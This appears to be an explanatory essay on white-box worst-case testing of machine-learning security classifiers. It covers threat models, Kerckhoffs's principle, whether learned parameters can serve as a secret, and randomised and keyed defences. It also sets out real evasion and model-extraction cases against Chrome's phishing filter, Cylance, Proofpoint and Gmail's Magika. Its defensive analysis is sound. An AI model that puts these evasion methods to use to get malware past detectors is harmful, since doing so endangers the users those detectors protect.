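# White-box worst-case testing of machine-learning security classifiers: when it is prudent and when it misdirects defence

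## What a white-box test assumes and where the rule comes from

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that labels files, web pages, messages or network traffic as malicious or harmless. Email services use these models to check attachments, and antivirus products use them to check files that match no known threat. Malware writers gain when the model is wrong, so its builders have reason to test it against simulated attacks as well as ordinary data. In white-box worst-case testing, the most demanding form of such testing, testers assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and look for the most harmful input that attacker could produce. Security researchers took this approach from cryptography, and they disagree about how well it helps people defend working systems.

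A team with a trained malware classifier, a stock of malicious and harmless files, and a limited budget has to decide what its imagined attacker knows before it runs any attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Magika, a Google model that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can pass the file to the right malware scanner. The paper considers two attackers. One has the exact parameters of the deployed model, meaning the numbers it learned in training. The other faces a defender who has kept a small set of secrets. Nasr and colleagues call the first a strong assumption, but it was true for Magika because Google had released the model publicly and Gmail was running the same parameters. The decision is harder for a team that has published nothing and keeps its classifier on its own servers.

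### Goal, knowledge and abilities

The attack considered here is evasion, in which an attacker changes a malicious input so that the classifier labels it harmless but the input still does its harm. A spammer who misspells the words a filter looks for is attempting a simple form of evasion.

To test against evasion, the team needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities that the defence has to withstand. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence itself because, they argue, a claim of robustness with no stated conditions is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

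In malware detection, the defender mainly cares about attackers whose goal is to make a malicious program pass as harmless, and may not care about those who get a harmless program blocked. The attacker's abilities cover which parts of the input they can change, and how far. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually cap the size of the change so that the picture still looks the same to a person. This cap means less for malware, since nobody judges a malicious file by its looks. The working-input constraint matters instead: the changed file, page or traffic must still function as the attacker needs.

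Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's design, parameters and defences. A black-box attacker doesn't know the parameters but may be able to submit inputs and see how the model classifies them. A grey-box attacker has part of the white-box attacker's knowledge, such as the features the model uses or a similar set of training data. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) divides knowledge more finely into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters and any feedback from the classifier.

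A test meant to vary only an attacker's knowledge can easily vary the attacker's abilities too. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests malware detectors against a white-box and a black-box attacker with the same goal. The white-box attacker sees the architecture, the parameters and the gradients (the directions in which a small change to the input most affects the model's output). The black-box attacker sees none of this, nor the training data. But the white-box attacker can also alter the numerical features directly, while the black-box attacker must produce a Windows program that still runs. Any gap between their success rates therefore combines the effects of knowing more and being allowed to do more.

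Grey-box attackers are the hardest to define because there are so many possible kinds. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a layered detector that checks for known signatures early on and also includes a model that inspects files without running them. The paper considers four attackers, ranging from one who is unaware of the components to one who knows both the signatures and the model. It acknowledges that a complete list would have to cover every combination of items an attacker might obtain, and that this number grows exponentially (ten items give 1,024 combinations).

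A white-box test makes this enumeration unnecessary. Carlini and colleagues note that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not the reverse. A test supports this inference only if it uses adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Average error and worst-case loss

An ordinary test measures clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has altered to evade it. This falls short for security, for a reason that also applies to software in general. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* that a reliable program has to cope with random faults, whereas a secure one has to cope with an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail at the worst possible time.

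The difference has a mathematical form. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ its true label, and $L$ the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The average-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

the mean loss over inputs as they come. The worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big],$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that the attacker may produce, including $x$ itself. In words: for each input, find the permitted version that does the most damage, record the loss on that version, and average the results. Carlini and colleagues write the formula with $A(x)$ as all inputs within some fixed distance of $x$. A malware team would instead take the versions of the file that the attacker can make and that still work. For a harmless file that no attacker touches, $A(x)$ contains only the file.

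An invented example with four malicious files shows how much the two figures can differ. Each file has two altered versions that still work. The loss is 1 if the classifier labels a version harmless and 0 if it labels the version malicious.

| File | Unaltered | Version 1 | Version 2 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

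The classifier misses one in four of the unaltered files, an average error of 25%. Four of the twelve entries get past it, so an attacker who picked among them at random would succeed 33% of the time. An attacker who always picks the best version of each file gets three files out of four past the classifier, so the worst-case loss is 75%.

Real files have far more than three possible versions, and random trials are a poor way to find the rare bad ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of showing even one failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it quickly. Testers usually can't find the exact maximum loss, so they approximate it with the best attack they can devise. The loss they achieve is a lower bound on the maximum, because a better attack could raise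 it.

The maximum in the formula depends only on the model and the permitted changes, not on what the attacker knows. Knowledge affects how close a particular attacker can come to that maximum. White-box access helps a tester because someone who has the parameters can usually search more efficiently than someone who has to guess from outside. A worst-case loss of 75% does not mean that three quarters of next month's malware will get through, since that would require every attacker to find the best version every time.

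### From military ciphers to machine learning

The assumption of a fully informed enemy is much older than machine learning. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like. Together they give what cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

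The secret part of a system, for Kerckhoffs, meant its tables, codebooks and machines, as distinct from the key. He argued on practical grounds that, even with no suspicion of treachery, a system held by too many people would be at risk in every engagement they fought. For that reason alone he condemned the codebook that the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. The principle does not oblige anyone to publish their method, however. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, points out that designers need only treat the method as public while they are creating it.

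Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, made the same assumption in 1949, partly to keep his mathematics manageable. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, he wrote that the enemy "knows the system being used". He anticipated the objection that this was unrealistic and gave two answers. First, if the enemy is unsure which of several ciphers is in use, the analyst can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He compared it with the theory of games, in which a player assumes that the opponent has discovered his strategy. In both fields, he added, the assumption clearly defines what the opponent knows. A tester's threat model needs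 to do the same.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called it open design in their list of design principles, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. A mechanism should rely on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than a design, and never on attackers' ignorance. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it before trusting it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. They noted in a footnote that some people disagreed with the principle, especially those used to military security. These critics generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret, because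 secrecy can make breaking in harder and increase the intruder's risk of detection.

A habit of thought called the security mindset developed alongside this rule about knowledge. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, who would then send the ants. He noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Some readers objected in the comments that good engineers study failure too. Pat Cahalan replied that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, though he allowed that these are often far more likely than malicious ones. The ant trick needs no inside knowledge, so the mindset is a reason to look for attacks but doesn't settle how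 much knowledge a test should assume the attacker has.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) applied the principle to machine learning in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, which studies a detector that flags network traffic lying too far from the average of recent traffic. They analysed poisoning, in which the attacker feeds in data that drags this average towards the attack, so their results do not carry over directly to evasion. Their reasoning about what the attacker knows is more general. They cite Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. They admit that the trained model may be harder to obtain, but argue that an attacker can nearly reconstruct this sort of detector by listening to the same traffic. They assume precise knowledge of the model only on that basis, so a team with another kind of classifier would have to justify the assumption separately.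 They also found that poisoning was easy for a fully informed attacker who could inject data without restriction, but that external limits, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, could make it arbitrarily difficult.

Biggio and colleagues argued that designers should simulate attacks before release instead of waiting to react to them, and set out a procedure for doing so. One of their trials used 20,000 emails from a public collection, half for training and half for testing. They compared eight spam filters, made from two kinds of simple classifier and four vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The simulated spammer knew the weight each filter gave to every word, and could insert or disguise words up to a fixed number per email. Without an attack, the eight filters performed much alike, so an ordinary test gave little reason to prefer any of them. After 30 to 50 changed words,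 depending on the filter, every spam email in the test passed as legitimate. The filters declined at different rates before that point, which gave the designer another basis for choosing between them. However, the simulated spammer only altered the filters' record of which words were present, and did not have to write an email that a recipient would still find persuasive.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues cited Kerckhoffs in advising anyone who evaluates a defence to assume that the adversary knows exactly how it works. They let the defender keep a small secret, comparable to a cipher key, which raises the question of whether anything in a trained model can serve as one. They also say that a test should suit its purpose, so a spam detector facing outsiders who have no access to the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

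Later work on malware has kept the assumption but differs on how realistic it is. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) assumes the attacker has access to the architecture, parameters and defences, and presents this worst case as part of a realistic threat model for production systems. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* calls the same access "potentially unrealistic" but values it for what it reveals about the worst case.

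### The dispute

The case for the white-box rule rests on three premises. The first is that details of a model leak. The second is that attacks carry over from one model to another, so an attacker can build an evasion on a substitute model, one trained or obtained to stand in for the real one, and then use it against the target. This is called a transfer attack. The third is that attackers become more skilled, so a method that only specialists can manage today may be common in a few years. Critics answer that few real attackers work in this way. Nasr and colleagues, who got malware past Gmail's scanners by this kind of method, acknowledge very few cases in which real adversaries have harmed a production system with gradient-based attacks, and report the usual explanation that an easier method is nearly always available. Critics argue that a team that hardens its classifier against the fully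 informed attacker may give up clean accuracy and money that it needs against more likely attacks.

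## Deciding what the defender may count as secret

Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret. A team that adopts white-box testing because of this principle therefore has to decide whether any part of a classifier corresponds to a key, since the test may withhold that part from the attacker. Researchers sometimes skip this step. In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) tested models that detect the domain names malware automatically generates to contact its controllers. They argue, by analogy with Kerckhoffs's principle, that such a classifier should be secure even if the attacker knows the system, so the attacker should have every parameter of the model. Of the 32 white-box attacks they built on this assumption, 19 got almost every malicious name past an unprotected classifier.

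But Kerckhoffs did not count the key as part of "the system", and a classifier's learned parameters (often called weights) might be the equivalent of the key. If they are, a white-box test is like giving the enemy both the cipher and its key, which would defeat any ordinary cipher.

### Two conditions for a secret

Carlini and colleagues expect a defender who keeps something secret to justify keeping it secret. They say the secret should generally be easy to replace, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one if it leaks. It should also be impossible to extract, so that an attacker who submits inputs and sees the outputs learns nothing about it. They give the example of a defence that fails because it adds the same secret random numbers to the model's output every time. An attacker who can work out the original output can subtract it from the output they receive to recover those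 numbers.

The condition about replacement recalls Kerckhoffs's rule about changing keys. He called the ability to change keys essential but warned that it was deceptive, because an army on a long campaign may not manage it in practice. He added that once the enemy had worked out one message, they could immediately read any later message in the same key. Similarly, an evasion that works against a classifier today will keep working until the owner changes something it depends on, so the speed of replacement matters too.

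### Algorithm, features, data and threshold

The algorithm, meaning the type of model and any defence around it, is a poor choice of secret because it is hard to replace. A team can't invent a new kind of malware detector after every leak. Carlini and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect the algorithm to stay secret even from a black-box attacker.

Features, the properties of an input that the model looks at, are easier to change, but attackers can often guess them. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who guesses which features a filter uses and then alters or removes them. Nasr and colleagues tested the effect of hiding such a choice in Magika, which reads 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. They trained a version that read from hidden positions, shifted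 by up to a few hundred bytes. Evasions built on a single substitute model were much less successful against this version. However, attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with randomly chosen positions brought the success rate back above 90%. Attackers who first sent probe files and observed their labels could narrow down the positions and needed less computing. The hidden positions therefore failed the condition about extraction.

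Training data is difficult to replace, because the malware it describes is already in circulation and other people hold copies. Drichel and colleagues took their malicious domain names from DGArchive, an open-source intelligence feed with 136 million of them. Their harmless names came from a university network that outsiders couldn't record, but an attacker could train a substitute model on a similar collection.

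The decision threshold is the score above which the classifier calls an input malicious. Changing it takes seconds, but the defender has little room to move it, because too low a threshold blocks harmless files and too high a threshold lets malware through. An attacker who can submit a series of files with gradually rising scores will see where the verdict changes. An attacker who can't may aim for a score well below any threshold the defender could plausibly use.

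### Why learned parameters make a poor key

The learned parameters look more promising. Nobody can guess them, and the defender can generate a new set by retraining with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Nasr and colleagues tried this with Magika, changing ten bytes per file. Evasions built on the target model itself succeeded 90% of the time, while evasions built on one substitute, trained with a different seed, succeeded against the target only 35% of the time. The researchers then trained more substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them. As they added substitutes, the success rate rose close to the 90% white-box rate, although the simulated attacker never learned the target's parameters.

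A defender can replace a model's parameters by retraining it, but this doesn't make the leaked information useless, whereas replacing a cipher key does. If the correspondents chose both keys at random, knowing yesterday's key doesn't help the enemy find today's. Two good models trained for the same task have to agree on most ordinary inputs, and the Magika results show that they share many of their mistakes as well. Retraining therefore keeps much of the behaviour that the attacker exploits.

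They do no better on extraction. Recovering the exact parameters by submitting inputs may be hard, but an attacker often needs only a model that behaves similarly.

Anyone who appeals to Kerckhoffs needs this argument before treating parameters as public. It is weaker than the argument for ciphers because it supports the assumption that an attacker can obtain a good approximation of the model with some effort, whereas a white-box test assumes that no effort is needed. For a team that keeps its model private, the difference between 35% and 90% is real protection against an attacker who will train one substitute and then give up. Nasr and colleagues also found that a target with a different architecture from the released model was harder to evade, and that even attackers with many varied substitutes were not guaranteed to succeed against a defender with a lot of computing power.

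### Fresh randomness

Some researchers have tried to build a secret into the classifier. The simplest kind is a random choice made anew for each input, so learning a past choice doesn't help the attacker with later inputs. For example, the system might add random noise to each input before passing it to the model. Carlini and colleagues accept this randomness as a legitimate secret as long as the attacker knows the range of possible choices and their probabilities.

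*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each image by a random amount and adding a random border, and claimed that this helped even against white-box attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) showed how to bypass this defence. The defence's designers had tested it against an attack that allowed for a small, fixed set of random choices, and had dismissed a stronger version as computationally impossible. The successful attack searched for a single alteration that worked on average across the whole range of choices, so the attacker did not need to predict which choice would come up.

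Other studies were more favourable. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) compared three randomised defences on images, using strong white-box attacks among others, and concluded that randomness could strengthen classifiers that were already trained. Yang used spam and network intrusion data, which are closer to what a security team handles. He added randomness to both the training and the use of a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, and reported that it became more robust.

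There is a further difficulty when the attacker can try again. Suppose a randomised classifier catches a particular malicious file with probability $p$ each time it arrives. If the attacker sends the same file $N$ times and the random choices are independent, the probability that the classifier catches it every time is

$$p^N.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the probability that all ten attempts are caught is about 0.35, so the file gets through at least once about 65% of the time. A fixed classifier that catches 90% of such files catches the same 90% however often the attacker resends them. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the attacker's advantage from repeated attempts against a randomised defence the "Nag Factor". Nicholas Carlini, the first author of the 2019 guide, also co-wrote this paper.

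Lucas and colleagues also measured how much of the protection in three randomised image defences came from the randomness. One of them, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it. Most of its protection came from the cleaning step. Under attack, DiffPure classified 88% of pictures correctly with random noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% when it used the same noise every time.

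The experiments used images, but the calculation about repeated attempts applies to any classifier if attempts take little effort and nobody notices them repeating. A mail service that blocks a sender after a few rejected files would remove much of the attacker's advantage. Fresh randomness meets the two conditions for a secret, but a team still has to check whether it stops any attacks.

### Keyed defences

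A keyed defence makes its random choice once, before training, and uses the same choice whenever the model runs. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) based one on Kerckhoffs's principle in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*. Their attacker knows the architecture and the data and can see the classifier's output for any input. Only the key, which controls a transformation of the input, is secret. They call this a grey-box setting and do not consider an attacker who also has the key.

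*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) claims to meet both conditions. The defender can replace the key by retraining the model, though this is slower than changing a password. The claim about extraction assumes that the attacker never sees the model's output when the correct key is in use. A mail filter can't meet that assumption, since anyone can send a message to their own account and see whether it arrives.

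*Sitatapatra* (2019) claims less for its keyed image classifiers. An attacker with access to one protected system can still watch its inputs and outputs and construct an evasion by standard methods, but the evasion fails on a system with a different key, which limits how far the damage spreads. This would suit a vendor with many customers, although the paper concedes that a separate key for every unit is impractical in products that sell for a few dollars. *The Taboo Trap* (2018), which describes a keyed detector of altered inputs, suggests a cheaper arrangement in which the vendor gives mass-market and industrial customers different keys and changes a key after an attack.

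Shi, Hsu and Bishop went further and offered a proof, though it depends on an assumption that they could support only by experiment. In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019), they combine many binary classifiers, each trained on a random grouping of the labels that is kept secret as part of the key. The proof covers an attacker who prepares all their queries in advance, but not one who makes tens of thousands of queries and chooses each based on the last answer. The number of possible keys grows exponentially with the number of labels, because the secret lies in how the labels that the attacker isn't interested in are grouped. A security classifier whose only labels are malicious and harmless has no such labels, so the scheme gives it no useful secret, a problem that the paper's image experiments don't show.

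Keyed defences are more than a laboratory idea, since Gmail now uses one that Nasr and colleagues developed after simpler measures had failed.

### The objection of Miller, Xiang and Kesidis

Some systems pair the classifier with an attack detector, which looks for signs that someone has altered the input. In *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) object to tests that assume the attacker knows both the classifier and the detector. They were answering earlier work which held that the designer of a defence must show that an attacker who knows about the defence cannot evade detection.

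That requirement included nothing about false alarms. A detector catches more attacks if its owner lets it raise more false alarms, but a working system can tolerate only a few. Miller and colleagues therefore read the requirement as a demand for nearly perfect detection at a low rate of false alarms. The attacker in such a test knows everything, including the detector's threshold, while the defender knows nothing about the attacker. Miller and colleagues suggest that this imbalance may make the requirement theoretically impossible to meet.

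Miller and colleagues argue that where a defence is not public, an attacker would need a well-placed insider to learn so much about it. Organisations have other protections against insiders, such as limiting what each employee knows and monitoring those with sensitive access. Miller and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a detector to defeat an insider by itself, so a test that assumes an insider should include these other protections too. They add that even an insider couldn't know everything if the system held several defences and picked one at random for each input.

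They think the fairer test gives the attacker the classifier but not the detector. They accept that a classifier is hard to hide, because the best type of model for a job is often common knowledge and an attacker with suitable data, or the ability to submit queries, can train a substitute. They consider a detector easier to hide because there are many possible designs, no standard one, and perhaps no natural way to query it. Nor had anyone shown that a detector the attacker built would react to the same inputs as the real one. In a footnote, they warn that the system must not answer "don't know" when the detector fires, because that would let the attacker query the detector.

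Miller and colleagues also expected a good detector to change how an attack's success depends on the size of the alteration, because a larger alteration is more likely both to fool the classifier and to set off the detector. They illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten categories, and a detector called ADA that looks for unusual activity inside the network. When the attacker knew only the classifier, at most about 13% of attacks both fooled it and escaped detection. When the attacker also knew the detector, the figure rose to about 25% at the attacker's best setting. Nearly all the altered images fooled the classifier, so ADA still caught roughly three quarters of them.

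These results are several years old, and the 25% is only what one white-box attack achieved. Miller and colleagues also report that another detector, trained on examples of known attacks, did badly against unfamiliar ones. Lucas and colleagues wrote in 2023 that adaptive attackers had broken many defences that first seemed to hold, and Drichel and colleagues gave a similar account in 2024. Neither paper set out to test ADA, so they do not show that it fails, but they make 25% an unsafe estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve against a detector like it.

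### Replies to the objection

The insider argument made by Miller and colleagues is stronger for a detector that stays on the provider's own servers than for one installed on customers' machines. Attackers can study an installed copy without help from an insider.

Carlini and colleagues reject tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. They call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that does not show how the defence will fare against later attacks. Carlini and a co-author used this kind of attacker in 2017 to show that some defences failed even when the attacker was unaware of them. Carlini and colleagues regret that the 2017 work did not make this purpose clear, and they ask researchers not to cite it in support of the weaker test.

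A hidden detector also does badly on the two conditions. When it fires, the security product has to act, and the attacker can often see the result because the message doesn't arrive. The defender can disguise the alarm as an ordinary verdict of "malicious", as the footnote implies, but the attacker doesn't need to know which component blocked the file. They can keep altering it until one version gets past both the classifier and the detector. This takes queries, though, and Miller and colleagues found that ADA could recognise the queries used to build a substitute image classifier when it examined them in batches, so a provider that watches for probing can make extraction harder.

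The more serious weakness of relying on a secret detector is that if it becomes known, the team has to design another. Until it does, every customer who runs the detector is open to the same evasion, whereas a stolen cipher key exposes only the people who shared it.

The proposal to choose among several defences at random offers less protection when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose there are three defences and one of them misses a particular file. A single attempt gets through a third of the time, but five attempts give the attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. If the system ran all three on every file and blocked it on any alarm, that file would never get through, though there would be more false alarms. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could send several versions, and claimed only that random choice would increase the attacker's work.

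### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

The replies do not answer one part of the objection, that the full-knowledge standard may require something nobody can build. Kerckhoffs expected a similar complaint about his own rule. He agreed that a system whose workings the enemy knew could not be mathematically undecipherable, but maintained that it could be undecipherable in practice. Good modern ciphers meet that standard, but no known general classifier does. Nasr and colleagues note that researchers have tried for more than a decade without solving the problem, and they aimed only to ensure that Magika was no longer the weakest part of Gmail's defences.

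Part of the reason is that the designer of a cipher is free to choose how it scrambles a message. Each binary digit added to the key doubles the number of keys the enemy has to try but adds very little work for the correspondents. A classifier has to give the right answers about real files, so its designer has much less freedom to make it unpredictable. The attacker also doesn't have to recover a secret, because one working file that the classifier mislabels is enough. Shi and colleagues cite arguments that such inputs may be inevitable when each input consists of a great many numbers. They had given up on eliminating these inputs and hoped to make them hard to find instead.

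Failing a white-box test is not enough reason to reject a classifier, because the alternatives will probably fail too. A cryptographer can discard a cipher that fails once its design is public, since better ones are available. A team testing classifiers can still learn which of them fails first and how much an attacker has to change to evade each one.

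## Finding out what attackers can learn about the model

People who argue for white-box testing assume that details of a model leak. A team can check this for its own classifier by listing every place where the model or its outputs leave the team's control, and working out who could collect them there. The list for a filter inside a popular web browser will be very different from the list for a detector on one company's private network.

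The team also needs to know what kind of information attackers can get. An attacker who has the parameters can run the model on their own machine, try as many versions of a file as they like, and calculate which changes help most. An attacker who knows only the features knows what to change but not how much each change would help. An attacker who sees scores can tell whether a change helped even when the classifier still blocks the file, while one who sees only verdicts learns just whether the file got through.

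### Published models

Publishing a model, as Google did with Magika, gives anyone full access to it, and the owner can't undo that. To check for this, a team can compare the deployed model file with every file the organisation has released, including old versions, demonstrations and research code. A released file that doesn't match exactly may still be a problem, because attackers can use a closely related model as a good substitute for the deployed one.

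If the organisation hosts the files itself, its records may show who downloaded them, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. The July 2026 version labels the acquisition of public models and data "Realized", but the use of research papers and company blogs only "Demonstrated" or "Feasible". The "Realized" label covers AI of every kind, so it is not evidence that criminals have used a published model to evade a security classifier.

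### Models inside client software

Many security products run their classifier on the user's computer. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, accepts that a white-box attack is possible when the detector is part of the client application. The attacker only has to install the product and reverse-engineer it.

In 2016, Liang, Su and colleagues reported in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* how much they had learned this way from Google's Chrome browser, which then had over a billion users. Chrome contained a filter for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords and other details. The researchers ran Chromium, the browser's development version, in a debugger, which shows what a program does step by step. By comparing the steps for a phishing page with those for a legitimate one, they found the part of the program that calculated the filter's score.

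The filter was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence. It had 2,130 rules. The first was a constant, and each of the others looked for between one and four features of the page, such as a word in the text or part of the address. If $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is the value (from 0 to 1) of its $j$-th feature on the page, the filter calculated

$$L = w_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{2130} w_i \prod_j v_{ij}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{e^L}{1+e^L},$$

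and treated the page as phishing if the score reached 0.5. Some weights were negative, so the features in those rules made a page look safer.

Liang and colleagues could read the weights directly from the computer's memory. Google had disguised the features by storing each as a hash, which nobody can practically turn back into the original text. But anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches one of the stored hashes. The researchers tried web addresses, phrases from ordinary text in seven languages, and short combinations of letters. They recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which gave them 84.8% of the rules in full and part of another 9.2%.

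The researchers then took 100 recent phishing pages and tried two kinds of evasion, adding features that lowered the score and removing features that raised it. Each method got all 100 pages past the latest version of Chrome. Adding six terms to one fake bank login page lowered its score from 0.9986 to 0.2784. Google's developers had expected such attacks to be limited or difficult, because disguising a page would make it look less like the real site. But because the researchers knew the rules, they could choose additions that were easy to hide from the visitor.

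The leak may also have weakened protection outside the browser. The filter was a local version of a classifier that Google ran on its servers to maintain a blacklist of phishing sites, which Firefox and Safari also used. Liang and colleagues reasoned that a page that fooled the local version was more likely to stay off the blacklist. A team that keeps its main model private should therefore check whether it also ships a smaller version that makes similar mistakes.

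Liang and colleagues suggested replacing the rules with a deep neural network, whose internal features are much harder to interpret. Google later added a neural network that judges a small screenshot of the page. In 2023, *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* showed that attackers didn't need to interpret the network. Miao, Feng and colleagues copied the model, about 3 megabytes, from the browser's memory and rebuilt it in a form that let them calculate gradients. They collected 135 real phishing pages that the network had caught and altered every one so that it got through. Each page took 10.7 minutes on average on a computer without a graphics processor. The 2016 method still worked on the older filter.

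These altered pages also had to deceive people. The researchers showed 23 computer science students original and altered pages, each for five seconds, and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students identified the alterations in only 34% of their answers about altered pages.

### The Cylance case

Cylance sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. On 18 July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes how its researchers got around the product by combining several small leaks, none of which would have been enough by itself.

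The product's detailed logs gave every file a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Patents and public talks explained the general design. The program code was obfuscated (made deliberately hard to read), but the researchers could still follow it. The product contained both the encrypted model and the means to decrypt it. The researchers could also write a small program that called Cylance's own scoring component, which let them test files as often as they liked without first decrypting the model.

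The model used 7,000 features, and many depended on the text found inside a program. Cylance also had a list of exceptions for families of harmless software that it had apparently struggled to classify. One of these was a popular online game. Skylight Cyber guessed that the main model might have learned to trust text from that game, and added some of it to the end of a known hacking tool. The tool still worked exactly as before, but its score rose from −852 to 999.

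Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. A later notice, CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), put the reported success rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's internal tests at 50%. The Center judged that an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked at either rate. Skylight's researchers said they were not AI experts, but they had extensive experience bypassing antivirus products.

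Cylance released an automatic patch on 21 July and said it had fully fixed the problem. It had removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, strengthened the model, and added checks for manipulation. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave enough room for tampering, though it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make this harder. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and published the list of text it had used. It hadn't been able to check the business edition.

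Vendors get little warning that someone is studying their model. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, reported that Skylight Cyber had not told Cylance about its findings before publishing them. Someone who studies an installed copy offline leaves nothing in the vendor's logs, so the vendor has to inspect its own product to find out what an attacker could learn. It can give the ordinary installer to staff who didn't build the model and ask them to find the model file, run it outside the product, and list the scores and features they can read.

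Obfuscation may now delay attackers less than it did in 2019. Elastic, a software company, says that large language models can undo some kinds of obfuscation in a reasonable amount of time. It adds that this depends on the kind used, so a vendor would have to test its own obfuscation.

Customers may also run the same product in different ways. BlackBerry's *CylanceV Admin Guide* describes a file analysis tool that can use a cloud model or, when it has no internet connection, a local model file. The cloud option keeps the parameters on BlackBerry's servers, but this protects them less if the local file contains the same model or a similar one. A team that describes its classifier as "in the cloud" should check for an offline mode.

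### Scores and verdicts

An attacker can learn about a model without having a copy of it. In the Proofpoint case of 2019, the company's email filter wrote scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. An attacker could collect these scores, train a model to imitate the filter, and use it to learn how to write malicious emails that scored better. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 as affected.

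Researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security used what they learned from the copy they had built to get past the live filter, according to AVID, a database of flaws in AI systems. They had no access to Proofpoint's parameters, but the copy was close enough to show which words improved a message's score.

*CVE-2019-20634* (2020), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. A leaked score doesn't give an attacker access to a system by itself, but a team deciding what its imagined attacker knows should still treat the scores as known.

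Attackers can also collect answers deliberately, by submitting inputs of their own. This is called model extraction or model stealing. The amount they learn from each query depends heavily on what the system returns, and the Chrome filter makes a convenient illustration. Suppose an attacker knows which features each rule uses but not the weights, and can get exact scores for pages of their choice. They can turn each score $s$ back into the filter's internal sum with

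$$L = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Each page then gives one linear equation in the 2,130 unknown weights, so 2,130 well-chosen pages are enough to calculate them all.

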